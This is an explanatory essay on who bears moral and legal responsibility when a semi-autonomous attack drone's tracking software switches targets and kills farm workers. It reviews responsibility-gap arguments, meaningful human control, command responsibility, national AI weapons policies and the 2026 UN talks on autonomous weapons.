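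A pilot who steers a drone by hand is the obvious person to blame for how it is steered, but if a machine takes over the steering, the blame does not necessarily pass to the machine.

### A strike on the wrong vehicle

In a hypothetical case, a battalion commander approves a drone attack on an armoured vehicle near a village. The pilot flies the drone over a hill, finds the vehicle on video and marks it as the target when the drone is 1,500 metres away. The hill cuts the link almost at once, and the drone flies on without the pilot's control for about 50 seconds. Dust briefly hides the vehicle. When it clears, a tractor has stopped alongside, and the software locks on to the tractor instead. The drone hits it and kills three farm workers.

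The company's engineers knew that the software could switch to a nearby object if something hid the target, and they said so deep in the technical manual. The testers followed a plan that used only lone vehicles. The buyer read a summary that reported a good hit rate. The planner chose the route over the hill to avoid a jammer. The commander had heard that the drone "works without a signal". The pilot had taken a one-day course that did not mention that the software could switch targets.

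The pilot could have turned the drone away until the last second if he had been steering by hand over a working link. With terminal guidance, the software takes over the steering but not the pilot's authority, because a program has no rights or duties. The commander had used her own authority earlier, when she approved a drone that would continue without a link. Once the link failed, nobody could exercise any authority over it. The table shows who holds control and authority after the change.

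| Person | Task | Authority | Blame is fair if | Possible legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Wrote the tracking software | Could fix it or advise against selling it | He hid the flaw or ignored an easy remedy | Perhaps a claim against his company |
| Tester | Measured hits on lone vehicles | Could report that the tests were too easy | She knew the drone would fly over busy roads and kept quiet | Discipline for neglecting a duty |
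| Buyer | Ordered the drones | Could demand more tests | He skipped the manual to meet a deadline | Discipline for neglecting a duty |
| Planner | Chose the route | Could propose another route or time | She knew the link would fail and warned nobody | Discipline for neglecting a duty |
| Commander | Approved the attack | Could refuse, delay or add limits | She knew of the flaw, or had good reason to ask | Discipline, or prosecution if she knowingly endangered civilians |
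| Pilot | Marked the armoured vehicle | Could refuse to mark it, or abort while the link lasted | He saw the tractor coming and marked the vehicle anyway | Discipline, or prosecution if he knowingly endangered civilians |

Legal liability changes least, because the law already assigned it to people and states. The results can still be odd. American courts, for example, generally protect a military supplier that built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers it knew about. In this case, the warning in the manual might protect the company even though nobody in the battalion had read it.

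### The argument that nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
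2. Some machines learn from experience and change their own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator is therefore responsible for what such a machine does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Programmers who have disclosed a weapon's limits pass the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for choices her orders did not determine. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow also holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons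 is wrong.

The second premise does not hold in the tractor case. The drone's software does not learn in flight, and its engineers had predicted the error it made. Negotiators have also tried to rule out the machines Matthias had in mind. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time.

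A program that never changes can still surprise people, since nobody can list every situation that will confuse it. A weapon's behavior is even harder to predict when it has to interpret a loosely worded order. But the first premise sets too strict a condition for blame. A quarry owner who sets off explosives without closing the road cannot predict which car a rock will hit, but people rightly blame him if a rock hits one. To be at fault, he only needed to know that the danger was serious and that he could reduce it.

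Sparrow's moral premise is also too strong. Suppose an artillery shell has a defect that no inspection could have found, and it falls short and kills a family. Perhaps nobody is to blame, yet few people would conclude that using artillery is always wrong. Sparrow could answer that such accidents are exceptions, while an autonomous weapon would cause them regularly. That argument is better, but it depends on how often the weapon fails and whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk.

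### Whether small contributions add up to blame

Helping to cause a death does not by itself make someone responsible for it. The driver who brought the drone's explosive charge forward helped to cause the deaths, but nobody would blame him for them. The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that people are involved all the way to the launch, since they designed, tested and bought the drone, planned its route and sent it. This reply correctly identifies people who helped to cause the deaths, but it does not show who is responsible for them.

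Suppose the link fails on half the flights over the hill, another vehicle is close to the target on a fifth of them, something briefly hides the target on a fifth, and the software then chooses the wrong vehicle half the time. If these events are independent, the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle is:

**0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one flight in a hundred**

Over 300 flights, the battalion should expect about three such strikes. The planner might know the first number, the reconnaissance pilot the second, and the engineers the last, but none of them knows that the risk is 1% per flight. Each could truthfully say that their own part looked reasonable and that the strike would probably not have happened if someone else had acted differently.

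If each of the six took reasonable care with what they knew, their minor oversights do not add up to serious blame for any one of them. The more serious fault may belong to whoever organized the work so that nobody had the job of combining the numbers. That was also someone's decision, though it might have been made years earlier and involved a committee.

If an official did combine them and approved the drone anyway, there is someone to question. She might explain that the older drones hit the wrong vehicle on 2% of flights, or that planners could avoid busy roads. The deaths could then be a tragedy she must answer for even though she did nothing wrong. But she would deserve blame if she had accepted the 1% to avoid paying for another test.

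American rules create such an official for some weapons. The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as the battalion's attack drone, are exempt. The drone would still have to go through ordinary testing and purchasing, but the exemption could eliminate the meeting where someone was most likely to put the facts together.

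The chain of human decisions ensures that there are people to question, but possibly none of them is to blame. For drones like this one, armed forces could close most of this gap in responsibility by giving a named person all the relevant information and the authority to refuse.

### Blaming the nearest operator

Investigators may also be too quick to blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame for something he had little power to control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

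One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

The battalion's pilot could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the drone's log shows when he confirmed the target but not that the software changed targets. An investigator would see only that the pilot confirmed an attack and a tractor was destroyed, so it would look as if the software had followed his instructions and he was guilty.

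A fair investigator would ask what the operator knew and what he could have done. Blaming him for the deaths would be unjust, because his course had not covered switching and he had neither video nor controls by the time the tractor arrived. Blame could be fair if he had seen the tractor approaching and marked the vehicle anyway. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown avoided unfairly blaming the Patriot crew by also examining their training and equipment.

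Official statements can encourage the narrower view. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news report, quotes a Pentagon official as placing responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command, not on the software. The official was right about the software but left out the people who built, tested and bought it. The Pentagon's own ethical principles make its personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as for using it.

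### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to address both problems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They give two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly.

Tracking means that the whole system, including its people, responds to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons that should guide it. In the attack near the village, one such reason is that the armoured vehicle is a military target and farm workers are not. A system that tracks this reason changes its behaviour when a tractor arrives.

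Tracing means that one can connect the outcome to at least one person in the system's design or use who understood what the system could do and accepted that others could hold her morally responsible for its effects. People similarly trace a drunk driver's crash back to his decision to drink before driving, even if he was unable to brake in time.

The strike on the tractor fails the tracking condition. The software followed a pattern in the picture and would have done the same if the nearby object had been an ambulance or another armoured vehicle. Manual steering would have done better here as long as the pilot could see, but an exhausted pilot with a blurred picture may also fail to notice the farm workers. A drone that could detect uncertainty and turn away after losing its target might satisfy the condition without a link to a pilot.

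Tracing fails less obviously, because people in the chain had the necessary knowledge but no one person had enough of it. The engineers understood the flaw but did not know that the drone would fly over this road, while the commander knew about the road but not the flaw. A one-page warning to the commander could have changed that, but adding a second officer to approve the attack with the same information would not have.

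These conditions are more useful for designing a system than for deciding a case afterwards. They don't specify how reliably a weapon must respond to reasons, so two people could agree about the 1% risk and disagree about whether the weapon responds reliably enough. But they explain why a live radio link is neither sufficient nor always necessary, as advocates of meaningful human command also argue.

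### What a commander must have known

The law of war already deals with people who did not carry out an attack themselves. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes that her subordinates committed even if she never ordered them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, are a main source of the rule. A prosecutor broadly has to establish three things:

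- The commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime.
- She knew about the crime, or had information that should have led her to conclude that they were committing it or about to.
- She did not take the feasible measures within her power to prevent it or punish those who did it.

The statute of the International Criminal Court has a somewhat stricter test for military commanders, which covers what they "should have known" in the circumstances. The United States has joined neither treaty, but it accepts that commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes.

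The rule fits the tractor case badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone cannot commit a crime, since it has no intentions, and the pilot did not commit one by marking a genuine military target. If the pilot had repeatedly fired at farm vehicles and the commander had ignored reports of it, she could be guilty under this rule. If the drone was faulty, a prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own conduct instead.

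Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and some tribunals have also convicted people who recklessly ignored the danger of hitting them. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, whether the error came from a person or a program. The law separately requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and to limit harm to civilians. A state may have to pay compensation for breaking these rules even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

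Suppose the commander learns what caused the strike and, a week later, sends the same drone over the same road with no new precautions. If it killed a second family, their deaths would be much harder to describe as an honest mistake, because she knew about the danger and could have reduced it, for example by choosing another route, waiting until the road was empty or using a drone with a fibre-optic cable.

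Targeting software makes it harder to know enough in the first place. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommendation from such software. An ally supplied the model, and a team she has never met gathered the intelligence over 16 hours. The software gives a confidence of 0.94, she has 90 seconds to decide, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. She also doesn't know whether to apply her own country's standard or the ally's.

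The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. This would take a few seconds and leave a record of what she knew. If she had heard that the origin of the data was unknown, she could not later claim that she had no warning. But the procedure could become a ritual, in which she repeats a confidence score of "0.94" without knowing how often the model is wrong at that score.

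### The official standards

Governments use similar phrases for the role people should play. The table lists the main ones, with the British, NATO and Australian positions taken from The Cove.

| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, directive of January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What is appropriate, and when the person must exercise judgment |
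| United Kingdom, Ministry of Defence policy | "appropriate human oversight", and "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context | How much involvement suits which context |
| NATO, principles for AI | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Who is responsible for which part |
| Australia, AI policy of March 2026 | Requires lawfulness, respect for stated values and proportionate controls | What a commander must do before approving a target that software recommended |
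| UN talks, draft of December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Whether judgment before launch is enough |

The Australian article treats the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related because the same law of war applies under each. This is broadly right. Replacing "judgment" with "oversight" or "control" would not have prompted the battalion commander to ask about switching.

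The Department of Defense addresses the problem more directly in its detailed requirements. Designers must make weapons that *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and test them in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or prompt for further input. People who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

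Tests with lone vehicles would have met those requirements poorly. But the rule on time and area would not have saved the farm workers, because the drone struck within the permitted time and area. The rule would have helped only if the designers had treated "the vehicle the pilot marked" as a limit and given the software a way to detect that it might have lost that vehicle.

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the UN talks, reports that the chair asked whether people can exercise judgment indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target. If they can, a commander who studies the road and sets tight limits has met the standard by the time the drone leaves. That seems reasonable for an isolated airfield, but less so for a public road.

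### Revising the American rules

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public text.

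The memorandum's section on accountability holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not settle who is responsible for a wrong strike. Another section could matter more to the battalion because it calls for AI that is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Nobody could monitor or correct the drone after it passed behind the hill. The revised directive would have to explain whether limits set before launch can make up for that.

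*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would write the duty of appropriate human judgment into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also wanted a database of failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

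The records would protect the battalion's pilot by showing when the software changed targets. The database could have warned the commander if another unit had already seen the fault, much as the false tracks in Jordan should have warned Patriot crews in Kuwait. The supervision requirement is harder to apply to a drone designed to keep flying when no one can supervise it. Compliance would depend largely on whether an automatic abort counted as a fail-safe.

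The Senate rules have committee approval, but they will bind the armed forces only if they survive in a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs. NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and Liang described its path through Congress as uncertain. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Even if the Senate rules become law, someone will have to enforce them, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that is supposed to check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

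### The decision in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits or bans weapons such as blinding lasers. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him listing a definition of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

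The December 2025 draft would require states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command, and to investigate incidents that might have broken the law. States should also train people in what the weapon can and cannot do, and give them displays they can understand. Responsibility could not pass to the machine. These measures would make it less likely that a pilot learns about a fault only after it has killed someone.

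Reaching consensus required compromises. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Türkiye stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the wording on control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress in the talks but was a good enough basis to start negotiating a treaty.

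The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed firmer limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the risk of targeting other objects, the ICRC described a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to ordinary passengers before the weapon strikes. Such a rule leaves a commander fewer judgments to make in advance, which makes it easier to hold her responsible for the ones that remain.

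The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that requires all 128 member states to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

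The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide later whether it is binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

The experts will also have to decide what the definition should cover. In the December 2025 draft, as in the American directive, it depends on whether a weapon selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. The battalion's attack drone would probably fall outside that definition, even though, under software control, it went on to hit a tractor that no person had chosen.
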